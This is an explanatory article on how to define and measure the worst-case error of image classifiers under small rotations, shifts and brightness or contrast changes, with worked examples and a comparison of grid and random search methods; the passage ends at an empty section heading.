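# Measuring the worst-case vulnerability of image classifiers to small geometric and photometric transformations

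## What are small geometric and photometric transformations, and why test classifiers with them?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "sorrel" or "basset". Many classifiers label a picture correctly but mislabel it after someone shifts it by a pixel, rotates it by a few degrees or brightens it slightly. To measure worst-case vulnerability, a tester searches for the most damaging of these changes to each test picture, within a stated limit, and counts the pictures that the classifier mislabels as a result.

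The mistakes are often ones that no person would make. *Geometric robustness of deep networks* (Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2017) shows a photograph of a sorrel horse that AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012, classifies correctly until a barely visible warp changes its prediction to "basset", a breed of dog. Such errors still occur. In *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026), a baseline model mistakes a rotated milk can for a cocktail shaker.

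### Classifiers, loss and clean error

A computer stores a grey picture as a grid of numbers, one per pixel, from 0 (black) to 255 (white). A colour picture has three such grids, for red, green and blue. Researchers in this field often use the same few collections of labelled pictures: MNIST (handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels), CIFAR-10 (photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes).

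Nearly all these classifiers are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers. Developers train a network by running labelled pictures through it and adjusting those numbers to lower the *loss*, a score for how badly the network did on a given picture. The loss is usually cross-entropy, which equals $-\ln p$ when the network gives the correct label a probability $p$. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, while a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. Because the loss changes gradually as the picture changes, unlike a score of "right" or "wrong", it is useful later for finding damaging transformations.

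Developers hold some labelled pictures back from training, and these form the *test set*. *Clean error* is the share of unmodified test pictures that the classifier labels wrongly. It estimates what Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017), in *The Robustness of Deep Networks*, call the risk,

$$R(f) = P\big(f(x) \neq y(x)\big),$$

the probability that classifier $f$ gives a picture $x$, drawn at random from the kind of pictures in question, something other than its true label $y(x)$.

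A classifier can have a low clean error and still be extremely fragile, as a toy example in the same review shows. Suppose every picture shows either a vertical or a horizontal stripe, and the vertical pictures are all imperceptibly brighter than the horizontal ones. A simple classifier can reach a clean error of zero using brightness alone. Subtracting a tiny constant from every pixel of a vertical picture, or adding one to a horizontal picture, then causes a misclassification, though the stripe's direction is unchanged. The test set cannot reveal this, because brightness and stripe direction always agree in it.

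### The transformations

A *geometric* transformation changes where pixels lie. A *photometric* one changes their values and leaves them in place.

For the geometric kind, put the origin at the centre of the picture. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, write a rotation by an angle $\theta$ followed by a shift of $(\delta u, \delta v)$ pixels as

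$$\begin{pmatrix} u' \\ v' \end{pmatrix} = M_\theta \begin{pmatrix} u \\ v \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} \delta u \\ \delta v \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_\theta = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\theta & -\sin\theta \\ \sin\theta & \cos\theta \end{pmatrix},$$

where $(u, v)$ is the old position of a pixel and $(u', v')$ the new one. Scaling sends $(u, v)$ to $(s_x u,\; s_y v)$. Shear, which slants a picture the way italics slant a letter, sends it to $(u + k_x v,\; v + k_y u)$. All of these are *affine* transformations, meaning that straight lines stay straight, and a tester can chain them together.

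Rotating the pixel at $(10, 0)$ by 5 degrees with no shift moves it to $(10\cos 5°,\; 10\sin 5°)$, or about $(9.96, 0.87)$. Pixels sit only at whole-number positions, so the software has to compute new values, which is called *resampling*. It usually works backwards, finding for each position in the new picture the point of the old picture that would have landed there. For the new pixel at $(10, 0)$, that point is about $(9.96, -0.87)$. Bilinear interpolation, the method that Engstrom and colleagues use, blends the four nearest old pixels in proportion to their closeness. Here the blend is about 84% of the pixel at $(10, -1)$, 12% of the one at $(10, 0)$, and a few per cent from the two at $u = 9$. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, instead round to the nearest pixel. With either method, rotation can blur or roughen edges and leaves empty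 corners to fill, and these side effects can influence the result of a test.

The photometric formulas are simpler. A brightness change adds a constant to every pixel value, $p' = p + \beta$, and a contrast change multiplies every value by a gain, $p' = \alpha p$. The software clips the results to the range 0 to 255. If two neighbouring pixels have values 100 and 150, a brightness change with $\beta = 20$ makes them 120 and 170, so the gap stays at 50. A contrast change with $\alpha = 1.2$ makes them 120 and 180, which widens the gap to 60. This gain also brightens the whole picture, so some software scales each value's distance from the average instead. To change colours, the software first converts each pixel to hue, saturation and lightness. Shifting the hue moves every colour the same distance round the colour wheel, for instance from red towards orange, and lowering the saturation moves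 colours towards grey.

The field has no agreed definition of a "small" transformation. Engstrom and colleagues allow rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of about 10% of the picture's width, which is 3 pixels on CIFAR-10. *DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017), a study of driving software, goes as far as adding 100 to every pixel value and tripling the contrast, changes that few people would call small. An error figure therefore means little without its *transformation range*, the set of parameter values that the test allows.

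### Why pixel noise is a different test

Most research on fooling classifiers has used another kind of change, in which an attacker may alter every pixel independently as long as the overall change stays under a limit. The altered picture $x'$ must satisfy $\lVert x - x' \rVert_p \le \varepsilon$, where $x$ is the original picture and $p$ sets how the change is measured. With $p = 2$ the measure is Euclidean distance, and with $p = \infty$ it is the largest change to any single pixel value. Carefully chosen noise of this kind, called *adversarial noise*, can fool a network while remaining invisible. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, illustrates it with a limit of 8 levels out of 255.

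That limit was meant to stand in for "looks the same to a person". Engstrom and colleagues point out that pictures close in pixel distance do look alike, but pictures can also look alike when they are far apart in pixel distance. For example, if a pattern of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, is shifted sideways by one pixel, it looks the same to a viewer, but every pixel changes from 0 to 255 or back, the largest change possible. Shifting a photograph has a less extreme effect overall, but still causes large pixel changes at sharp edges. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) uses a shift of all pixels up by one position as its example of an invisible change that the pixel limit misses. A mild brightening by 20 levels also exceeds an 8-level limit at every pixel that has room to brighten.

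Training a classifier to resist adversarial noise does not necessarily make it resist rotation. In 2017, Engstrom and colleagues searched for combinations of rotation and shift that caused errors in ordinary networks and in networks trained on adversarial noise. They measured worst-case error, the share of test pictures that a network mislabels under at least one transformation in the range searched. On MNIST, this was 74% for the ordinary network and almost 99% for the noise-trained one. On CIFAR-10, noise training reduced it only slightly, from 97% to 94%.

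Small geometric and photometric transformations also allow far fewer possibilities than arbitrary pixel changes. A rotation plus a shift has three parameters, and a brightness change has one. Since pixel values are whole numbers, Pei and colleagues count only 511 brightness settings, from −255 to 255, that could matter. Unrestricted changes to the pixels of one MNIST image can produce $256^{784}$ different images, a number with almost 1,900 digits. A tester can therefore try every brightness setting but only a negligible fraction of the possible pixel changes. A failure under a small transformation is also more telling, because so few changes were available to cause it.

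Small geometric and photometric changes can also occur without an attacker, such as when a camera tilts or a cloud passes, while adversarial noise normally requires one. Kanbak and colleagues call geometric changes "more natural than additive perturbations" because they can represent a change of viewpoint. Tian and colleagues cite a fatal crash in 2016 in which a Tesla on autopilot failed to recognise a white truck against a bright sky.

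This argument has a limit, because transformations in ordinary use are not chosen to cause errors. If a classifier fails on a picture at only one rotation in a thousand, a worst-case test counts a failure that a driver may never meet. But random transformations also cause errors, which supports the argument. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network of Engstrom and colleagues had an error of 7% on unmodified images and 39% with rotations and shifts drawn at random from the range. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, tested six models from OpenAI's CLIP and Meta's DINOv2 families, which turn pictures into lists of numbers that other programs then classify. Nine everyday edits, including changes to brightness and contrast, generally shifted those numbers a good deal, with no adversary involved. In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications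 for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026), every network tested lost accuracy steadily as the rotation grew from 0 to 20 degrees, including versions designed to withstand shifts.

### The assumption that the label survives

All of these tests assume that the transformation leaves the true label alone. Borji writes the assumption into his definition of an adversarial example. Let $g$ be an oracle that always knows the true label. Then $x'$ counts as an adversarial example for $x$ if

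$$g(x') = g(x) \quad \text{and} \quad f(x') \neq g(x).$$

Nobody has such an oracle. Testers generally choose a range of transformations that seems safe and reuse the original label throughout it, without checking the first condition for each picture.

With digits, it is easy to choose a transformation that changes the correct label. A 6 turned upside down is a 9, so *Meta Pseudo Labels* (2020), a paper on training classifiers partly with distorted pictures, left out rotations for a collection of house-number digits. It also left out sideways shifts, because an 8 pushed half out of the frame can look like a 3. Photographs tend to fail differently. According to *Learning to Compose Domain-Specific Transformations for Data Augmentation* (2017), such operations almost never turn a plane into a car but may often turn it into an unrecognisable "garbage" picture. In a worst-case test, one garbage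 picture anywhere in the range is enough to mark the original as a failure, and a search for the most damaging transformation will tend to find it.

In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) measured how much image change people can tolerate, rather than guessing. About 2,000 people saw pictures for a fifth of a second each and said whether they showed a car. Some pictures were originals, and others had undergone one of eight changes, including changes of brightness, contrast and colour. The team scored each changed picture by how much visible information it had lost, from 0 for none towards 1, because the same setting can help in one picture and hurt in another, as when a dark photograph and a pale one are both brightened. They then found the score at which people's accuracy fell significantly. For contrast on ImageNet pictures it was 0.77, and for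 random colour changes only 0.48.

A tester can use those thresholds as limits, knowing that people can still do the task up to that point. However, they hold for one task and one kind of picture (on CIFAR-10 the contrast threshold was 0.63). None of the eight changes was a rotation, shift, scaling or shear, so the experiment offers no guidance on geometric ranges. Engstrom and colleagues chose their geometric ranges to keep pictures visually similar to the originals, and readers have to decide whether a 30-degree rotation does so.

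### Where the tests came from

Earlier studies of how classifiers respond to transformations mostly varied one parameter at a time, used very simple images, or covered only one type of classifier. *Manitest* (Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) proposed a method for any classifier and for combinations of shift, rotation and scaling. The method finds the smallest transformation that changes the classifier's label for an image, then averages the size of that transformation over many images. On MNIST, two classifiers with nearly equal test errors (0.7% and 0.8%) differed clearly in their resistance to shifts. On CIFAR-10, barely perceptible transformations changed a three-layer network's label for many images.

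Three groups applied the idea to larger networks in 2017. Kanbak and colleagues built a faster search that follows the network's gradient and ran it on networks trained on ImageNet. They believed this was the first quantitative study at that scale. Pei and colleagues used the fact that pixels are discrete to enumerate every distinct picture that a transformation can produce, and found thousands of violations across fifteen systems, five of them commercial image-recognition services. Engstrom and colleagues tested every point on a grid of rotations and shifts, and the accuracy of a standard ImageNet network fell from 76% to 31%. These results are not directly comparable, because Fawzi and Frossard, like Kanbak and colleagues, report how far a picture must move before the label changes, whereas Engstrom and colleagues fix the range in advance and report how many pictures are still classified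 correctly throughout it.

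## How is worst-case vulnerability defined?

Worst-case error is the classifier's worst score on each image across all transformations in the range, averaged over the test set.

Let $T_\theta(x)$ be the image $x$ after a transformation with parameters $\theta$, which may be an angle, a shift, a change of brightness or several of these together. Let $\Theta$ be the transformation range, and let $\theta = 0$ stand for no change. For the $i$-th test image $x_i$, with true label $y_i$, the error of classifier $f$ under one transformation is

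$$e_i(\theta) = \mathbf{1}\big[f(T_\theta(x_i)) \neq y_i\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The maximum of $e_i(\theta)$ over the range is 1 as soon as a single transformation causes a mistake. For a test set of $n$ images,

$$E_{\text{worst}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,\max_{\theta \in \Theta}\, e_i(\theta).$$

The following invented test is small enough to check by hand. It has five images and a range of four transformations, the first of which is "no change".

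| Image | No change | Rotate by 5° | Shift by 1 pixel | Brighten by 20 | Worst in the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | right | right | right | right |
| B | right | wrong | right | right | wrong |
| C | right | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| D | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| E | right | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| Share wrong | 20% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 80% |

Image D gets the same wrong label every time. Four of the five rows contain at least one mistake, so the worst-case error is 80%, even though 13 of the 20 individual answers are right.

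The range here is measured from each picture as it is. In *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019) would ideally take the worst case over a group of naturally occurring images that are slightly rotated or shifted versions of one another. But nobody knows where in its group a given image lies. Suppose photographs of a street sign tilt by up to 10 degrees either way. A photograph that already tilts 10 degrees to the right should only be turned left, by up to 20 degrees. A tester who does not know the tilt has to allow 20 degrees in both directions, and will therefore also try a 30-degree tilt that never occurs. As Yang and colleagues note, searching this wider range gives an upper bound on the worst case over the group.

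### Scoring by loss, margin or probability

A tester can replace "right or wrong" with a continuous loss $\ell$, such as cross-entropy:

$$L_{\text{worst}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,\max_{\theta \in \Theta}\, \ell\big(f(T_\theta(x_i)),\, y_i\big),$$

where $f$ now returns probabilities and not a single label. Engstrom and colleagues set up their search for damaging rotations and shifts in this form, with the loss as a stand-in for the chance of a mistake.

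Loss is an imperfect stand-in for misclassification when there are more than two labels. Suppose that after a rotation the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.40 and two wrong labels 0.35 and 0.25. Its answer is right, with a loss of 0.92. After a shift, it gives the correct label 0.45 and one wrong label 0.55. Its answer is wrong, but the loss is lower, at 0.80. A tester who keeps only the transformation with the highest loss would keep the rotation and record the image as safe.

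Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks*, use a margin instead, which avoids this. If $F_k$ is the network's score for label $k$, the margin is

$$m(\theta) = F_y(T_\theta(x)) - \max_{k \neq y} F_k(T_\theta(x)),$$

the lead of the correct label over its closest rival. It is 0.05 for the rotation above and −0.10 for the shift. The worst transformation is the one with the smallest margin, and if even that margin is positive, nothing in the range fools the classifier on this image.

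Another option is the largest drop in the probability of the correct label, $\max_\theta\,[p_i(0) - p_i(\theta)]$, where $p_i(\theta)$ is that probability after transformation $\theta$. Unlike a count of wrong answers, this measure includes drops that are too small to make the prediction wrong. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) shows the correct label's score falling abruptly after one-pixel shifts. It also reports that shifting a randomly chosen image down by one pixel changed a network's output with a probability as high as 30%.

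Continuous scores are useful for searching but hard to interpret as the main reported result. Because cross-entropy has no upper limit, a high mean loss can come from many small errors or a few very large ones. An image whose correct label gets a probability of one in a million has a loss of 13.8, about as much as seventeen images with the mild mistake above combined. A worst-case error of 80%, however, always means that four in five images are misclassified under at least one transformation in the range.

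### Average-case error and the scale in between

Average-case error replaces the maximum with an expectation:

$$E_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim P}\big[e_i(\theta)\big],$$

where $P$ is a probability distribution over the range. If the four transformations in the table are equally likely, this is the share of wrong cells, 7 out of 20, or 35%. It is the figure to use when changes arrive by chance and the user wants to know how often the classifier will be wrong.

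The average-case error depends on $P$. If "no change" occurs 97% of the time and each of the other three transformations 1% of the time, the average-case error in the example falls to 20.6%, barely above the clean error. The worst-case error stays at 80%, because a maximum doesn't depend on how likely each transformation is. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) defines the corresponding average-case accuracy, with a $P$ meant to approximate how often each kind of damage occurs in the real world. These frequencies are hard to know, and one practical advantage of the worst-case error is that it doesn't require them.

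Worst-case error can also be misleading. In *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) imagine a network that diagnoses disease from medical images, where differences in equipment add random noise. On 80% of the images, no noise within the range causes a mistake, but on the other 20%, random noise often does. They would prefer a network that withstands 95% of random changes overall, even if a search could find noise that causes mistakes on many more images. If, for example, random noise causes a mistake half the time on the weak 20%, the first network misdiagnoses 10% of noisy images despite its better worst-case error, compared with 5% for the network they prefer.

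Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, suspect that what people want lies between the two, and propose a scale that joins them. For each image they compute

$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim P}\big[\ell(\theta)^q\big]\Big)^{1/q},$$

where $\ell(\theta)$ is the loss under transformation $\theta$. Setting $q = 1$ gives the average loss, and as $q$ grows, the largest losses count for more and more until only the maximum matters. If four equally likely transformations give losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 4.6, the result is 1.2 at $q = 1$, 2.3 at $q = 2$, 4.0 at $q = 10$ and 4.6 in the limit. The weakness is the choice of $q$. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) objects that its value has no clear relationship to the robustness of the classifier that results from training with it. A reader can picture "the worst rotation within 10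 degrees" but not "$q = 10$".

### One transformation for the whole test set

In worst-case error, each image gets its own most damaging transformation. Set-level worst case instead applies one transformation to every image and looks for the one that does the most harm overall:

$$E_{\text{set}} = \max_{\theta \in \Theta}\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i(\theta).$$

The set-level worst case differs from $E_{\text{worst}}$ only in the order of the maximum and the mean. In the table, it is 40%, the highest share in the bottom row among the four transformations. Worst-case error is twice that, 80%, because images B, C and E fail under different transformations.

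This is the natural measure for a fault that affects all pictures alike, such as a camera mounted at an angle or a badly set exposure. *Addressing Model Vulnerability to Distributional Shifts over Image Transformation Sets* (Volpi and Murino, 2019) uses it for sequences of colour, brightness and contrast changes, to find which general shift in appearance a model handles worst. $E_{\text{worst}}$ is the appropriate measure for an attacker who can edit each picture separately.

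Published formulas do not always keep the two apart. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that researchers often formulate adversarial robustness as

$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_p < b}\; P\big(f(x+\delta) = y\big),$$

where $\delta$ is the added noise and $b$ its limit. The minimum stands outside the probability, so, taken literally, a single $\delta$ has to serve for all images. Yet the standard definition of adversarial risk, as Wang, Webb and Rainforth give it, puts the maximum inside the average and so allows a new $\delta$ for each image. Anyone comparing two papers should check where the maximum or minimum stands.

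### Changed labels and wrong labels

A "mistake" on a transformed image $x'$ can mean three things. With $c$ for the true label, Wang, Webb and Rainforth list them as

- prediction change: $f(x') \neq f(x)$;
- corrupted instance: $f(x') \neq c(x)$;
- error region: $f(x') \neq c(x')$.

Worst-case error uses the corrupted-instance form, which compares the prediction on the transformed image with the original image's true label. The error-region form is closer to what most people would mean by a mistake, but it needs the all-knowing oracle in Borji's definition. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) notes that the prediction-change and error-region forms coincide if the transformed images still look the same to people and the classifier labeled the originals correctly.

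Using prediction change gives the label-change rate:

$$E_{\text{change}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,\max_{\theta \in \Theta}\,\mathbf{1}\big[f(T_\theta(x_i)) \neq f(x_i)\big].$$

In the example it is 60%, because images B, C and E change label while D keeps its wrong one. The measure is useful when a tester has many images but no true labels, or cares only about stability, as in a system that tracks an object from one video frame to the next. However, a network that always gives the same wrong answer gets a perfect score.

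Some papers report the complement, $1 - E_{\text{change}}$. *Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024), a study of small shifts in recent models, uses "adversarial robustness" for this quantity, the share of images whose label stays the same under every allowed shift. It uses "consistency" for the probability that the label stays the same under one random shift. Consistency is always at least as high as adversarial robustness, because a label that stays the same under every shift also stays the same under a random one.

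The "flip probability" of Hendrycks and Dietterich differs from the label-change rate. For gradual changes such as rotation, they make a sequence of frames and count how often the prediction differs between neighbouring frames. If a sequence of 31 frames has one label for the first half and another for the second, only one of the 30 steps is a flip. The flip probability is then about 3%, although the image still counts towards the label-change rate.

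### Why worst-case error cannot be lower than clean error

Fix any one transformation $\theta$ in the range. For each image, $e_i(\theta)$ is at most the maximum over the range, because $\theta$ is one of the candidates for that maximum. Averaging over the images gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i(\theta) \;\le\; E_{\text{worst}} \qquad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta.$$

If the range includes "no change", setting $\theta = 0$ gives $E_{\text{clean}} \le E_{\text{worst}}$. Choosing the most damaging $\theta$ gives $E_{\text{set}} \le E_{\text{worst}}$. Average-case error is a weighted mean of the errors under the individual transformations, so it cannot exceed the largest of them, which is $E_{\text{set}}$. Therefore $E_{\text{avg}} \le E_{\text{set}} \le E_{\text{worst}}$. In the example, these three errors are 35%, 40% and 80%.

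Worst-case error can be lower than clean error if the range of transformations doesn't include "no change". Suppose a test set contains one picture, a slanted 7 that the classifier misclassifies unless it is rotated by 5 degrees. If the range contains only that rotation, clean error is 100% and worst-case error is 0%.

Average-case error can be higher or lower than clean error. Engstrom and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on randomly rotated and shifted images. Its error was 34.0% on clean images and 31.4% under random transformations. Its worst-case error was 67.1% on their grid of transformations, which includes "no change".

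The inequality also helps reveal a weak search. For the same network, a search that followed the gradient of the loss gave an error of 33.95%, slightly below the clean error of 34.04%. The true worst-case error cannot be lower than the clean error, so the search must have missed some images that the network misclassified even without a transformation.

The gap between worst-case error and clean error has a direct meaning. An image that the classifier gets wrong without any change already has a maximum of 1, and no transformation can make that worse. An image that it gets right adds to worst-case error only if some transformation causes a mistake. For each image, then,

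$$\max_{\theta} e_i(\theta) = e_i(0) + \big(1 - e_i(0)\big)\max_{\theta} e_i(\theta),$$

and averaging over the test set gives

$$E_{\text{worst}} = E_{\text{clean}} + E_{\text{added}}.$$

Added error is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly when unmodified but incorrectly under at least one transformation in the range. In the example, the 20% clean error comes from D, and the 60% added error comes from B, C and E. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) proves the same split for pixel noise and calls the added part "boundary error".

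Here added error equals the label-change rate only because D's label never changes. If brightening gave D a different wrong label, the label-change rate would rise to 80% and added error would stay at 60%. Added error can never exceed the label-change rate, because every answer that goes from right to wrong has changed.

Added error is a poor measure on its own. Zhang and colleagues show this with points on a line from 0 to 1, which is divided into strips of width $\varepsilon$ whose true labels alternate between "positive" and "negative". The tester may move each point by up to $\varepsilon$. A classifier that always answers "positive" has no added error but is wrong half the time. A classifier that labels every point correctly has a clean error of zero, but its added error and worst-case error are both 100% because every point can be moved into a neighbouring strip.

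The constant classifier therefore has a worst-case error of 50%, compared with 100% for the perfect classifier. This happens only because a point that crosses into the next strip has a new true label, while the measure still uses the old one. Under the error-region definition, the perfect classifier would make no mistakes. An image test has the same flaw if its range of transformations is wide enough to turn one class into another.

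### Distance to the nearest change of label

The measure that Fawzi and Frossard proposed needs no fixed range. Their score for an image is the size of its minimal fooling transformation, the smallest one that changes the label:

$$\Delta(x) = \min_{\theta}\,\frac{d_x(0,\theta)}{\lVert x \rVert} \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(T_\theta(x)) \neq f(x).$$

Here $d_x(0,\theta)$ is a distance from "no change" to the transformation, and $\lVert x\rVert$ is the overall size of the image's pixel values. Dividing by $\lVert x\rVert$ stops a brighter copy of an image from scoring higher merely because its pixel values are larger. The classifier's score is the mean of $\Delta(x)$ over many images. A higher score is better, unlike an error rate. Manitest and ManiFool, the later search by Kanbak and colleagues, are both methods for estimating this score.

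Choosing $d_x$ is the hard part. The length of the parameter vector is a poor choice because its entries have different units. A 5-degree rotation with a 2-pixel shift has length $\sqrt{5^2+2^2} \approx 5.4$, but with the angle in radians (0.087), the length is 2.0, nearly all of it from the shift. A given transformation also has the same length for every image, even though rotating a page of text changes the image a great deal and rotating a plain disc about its centre changes nothing.

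Another candidate is the pixel difference between the original image and the transformed one, $\lVert x - T_\theta(x)\rVert$. This does depend on the picture, but it stops growing too soon. Fawzi and Frossard give the example of an object on a black background that moves just far enough not to overlap its old position. Moving it much further and rotating it leaves the pixel difference the same. A classifier that still recognises the object after the large movement should score higher than one that copes only with the small movement, but the distance is the same for both movements.

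Their solution is to measure along the way. Imagine the transformation happening gradually, as a film that starts with the original image and ends with the transformed one. Add up the small pixel differences between successive frames, and choose the route from start to finish that makes the total as small as possible. For a route $\gamma(t)$ through the possible transformations, with $t$ running from 0 to 1,

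$$L(\gamma) = \int_0^1 \left\lVert \frac{d}{dt}\,T_{\gamma(t)}(x) \right\rVert dt, \qquad d_x(0,\theta) = \inf_{\gamma:\,0 \to \theta} L(\gamma),$$

where "inf" means the smallest value, or the limit that the lengths approach if no route attains it.

A simple example is a row of black pixels (value 0) with one white pixel (value 1), where only sideways shifts are allowed. After a shift of one pixel, two positions differ from the original by 1 each, so the pixel difference is $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.4$. A shift of five pixels gives the same pixel difference, but the path length, with linear blending between positions, increases from 1.4 to 7.1.

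Fawzi and Frossard's scores are difficult to picture. On MNIST digits, two classifiers scored 1.7 and 2.1 for shifts, and neither score converts into a number of pixels, because a one-pixel shift covers more distance in a finely textured picture than in a smooth one. Engstrom and colleagues call the measure "harder to interpret" than a fixed range of angles and shifts.

Kanbak and colleagues also measure vulnerability to random transformations, using the same distance scale as the worst-case measure. They define it as the smallest distance at which random transformations change the label at least half the time. Comparing the two measures distinguishes a classifier that fails only for rare transformations close to the original image from one that fails in most directions at the same distance.

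Like the label-change rate, the minimal distance compares the new label with the old prediction rather than the true label. A misclassified image therefore raises the mean distance if its wrong prediction is hard to change. The mean also depends on which images are in the test set. *Towards an Intrinsic Definition of Robustness for a Classifier* warns that if a test set leans towards easy or hard examples, a difference in mean distance between two classifiers is weak evidence that one is more robust. The same 2020 paper uses "worst-case robustness" for the minimal distance of the most fragile image in the data, which differs from the worst-case error defined above and can change when one image is removed.

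### What a fixed range and a minimal distance hide

Suppose classifier P first makes a mistake at a rotation of 6 degrees on each of five images, while classifier Q first makes a mistake at 1 degree on four of them and at 26 degrees on the fifth. Both have a mean distance to the first mistake of 6 degrees. With rotations of up to 3 degrees, worst-case error is 0% for P and 80% for Q. With rotations of up to 10 degrees, it is 100% for P and still 80% for Q. The mean alone doesn't reveal Q's fragility under tiny rotations. A single range would also give an incomplete comparison, because P does better up to 3 degrees and Q does better up to 10.

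Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, recommend plotting the error against the size of the range. For a distance $d$ between images, their robustness curve is

$$R(r) = P\big(\text{there is an } x' \text{ with } d(x,x') \le r \text{ and } f(x') \neq y\big).$$

At $r = 0$ the curve gives the clean error. At any other $r$ it gives the worst-case error over transformations up to $r$, which is also the share of images whose nearest mistake lies within $r$. The area between the curve and the 100% line is the mean distance to a mistake, where images that are already wrong have a distance of zero. This area is the same for P and Q, even though their curves cross.

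Curves also cross in practice, as Risse and colleagues found when they compared CIFAR-10 networks under pixel noise. With a limit of 1 level out of 255, a network trained on adversarial noise had an error of 38%, against 43% for a network trained with another defence, robust loss. At 4 levels the order reversed, with errors of 68% and 57% respectively. Of 22 conference papers on adversarial robustness that they checked, 12 reported only one limit. Their evidence concerns noise, but the argument does not depend on the type of change made to the image. *CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests classifiers on gradually increasing changes such as snow, likewise found that the average drop in accuracy and the drop at a particular strength can lead to different conclusions about a model.

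Even a full curve doesn't show how much of the range causes errors. Engstrom and colleagues tested this on their grid of rotations and shifts and found that most images were misclassified at only a few grid points, but a significant fraction were misclassified at 20% or more of them. The minimal distance is similarly limited because it records only the nearest failure. In the same experiments, the angles that fooled a network did not form a single continuous range, so a classifier may mislabel an image at 4 degrees, classify it correctly at 6 and mislabel it again at 20.

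## How is the worst transformation for an image found?

The definition of worst-case error contains a maximum over the transformation range, which a tester usually has to search for. The tester transforms the image, runs the classifier on the result, and repeats until the classifier makes a mistake or the budget runs out. Search methods differ in how they pick the next transformation to try, and this can greatly change the measured error. For one ImageNet network, the error was 37% with one method and 69% with another.

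### Grid search

A grid search tries every point on a regular grid over the range of transformations. Engstrom and colleagues combine 31 rotation angles, spaced 2 degrees apart from −30 to 30 degrees, with five horizontal and five vertical shifts, for a total of 31 × 5 × 5 = 775 points. The shifts are −3, −1.5, 0, 1.5 and 3 pixels on CIFAR-10, and −24, −12, 0, 12 and 24 pixels on ImageNet.

The tester needs only the classifier's outputs, so the method also works on a commercial service whose inner workings are secret. The search for each image can stop as soon as the classifier mislabels a transformed version. An image that the classifier always labels correctly takes all 775 runs, so 10,000 such images would take 7.75 million.

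A grid with $m$ values for each of $d$ parameters has $m^d$ points. Adding ten scale settings to the grid above increases it to 7,750 points, and then adding ten contrast settings increases it to 77,500.

Testing each kind of transformation separately saves time but misses many failures. The standard MNIST network of Engstrom and colleagues had an error of 10.2% on a grid of shifts alone, 29.0% on a grid of rotations alone, and 74.0% on a grid that combined them. Even if no digit failed both separate tests, the two would account for only 39.2% of the test set, so at least a third of the digits failed only when a rotation and a shift were combined.

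### Worst-of-k search

A worst-of-k search draws $k$ transformations at random from the range and keeps the most damaging one. It needs the same access to the classifier as grid search, and the tester controls the amount of computation by choosing $k$.

Suppose a share $p$ of the range makes the classifier mislabel a given image. One random draw misses that share with probability $1-p$, and $k$ independent draws all miss it with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance of finding at least one fooling transformation is therefore

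$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

| Share of the range that fools the classifier | Chance with 10 draws | Chance with 100 draws | Draws needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | over 99.9% | 14 |
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | 59 |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 2,995 |

Ten random draws will usually find a failure if the classifier fails on many transformations of an image, but will rarely find one if the failures are confined to a single narrow range. Most images that Engstrom and colleagues tested failed at only a few grid points, but about 10% of the correctly labelled MNIST digits failed at a fifth or more of them.

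Because images vary in this way, a tester also can't use the average-case error as $p$ in the formula. On CIFAR-10, a random transformation fooled the standard network 39% of the time. If $p$ were 39% for every image, ten draws would fool the network on 99% of them. The measured figure was 80%, because the average includes some images that almost any transformation turns into errors and others that very few do.

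The number of parameters does not appear in the formula, but it can still matter because adding parameters may shrink $p$. Wang and colleagues compared random draws with a grid on an ImageNet network. For rotations of up to 20 degrees, both methods left accuracy at 58%. For rotation, shift and scaling together, random draws left accuracy at 49% and the grid left it at 46%, so the random search missed some failures that the grid found.

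Some published worst-of-k figures come from a weaker search than picking the worst of k transformations for each image. *Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers* (2023) reports a worst-of-30 test on ImageNet with shifts of up to 15 pixels, but it picks one worst shift for each batch of 64 images. The result therefore lies between the set-level worst case and the worst-case error. The paper warns that the figure depends on the batch size, and adds a run on 2,000 images with one image per batch to show the lowest performance.

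### First-order search

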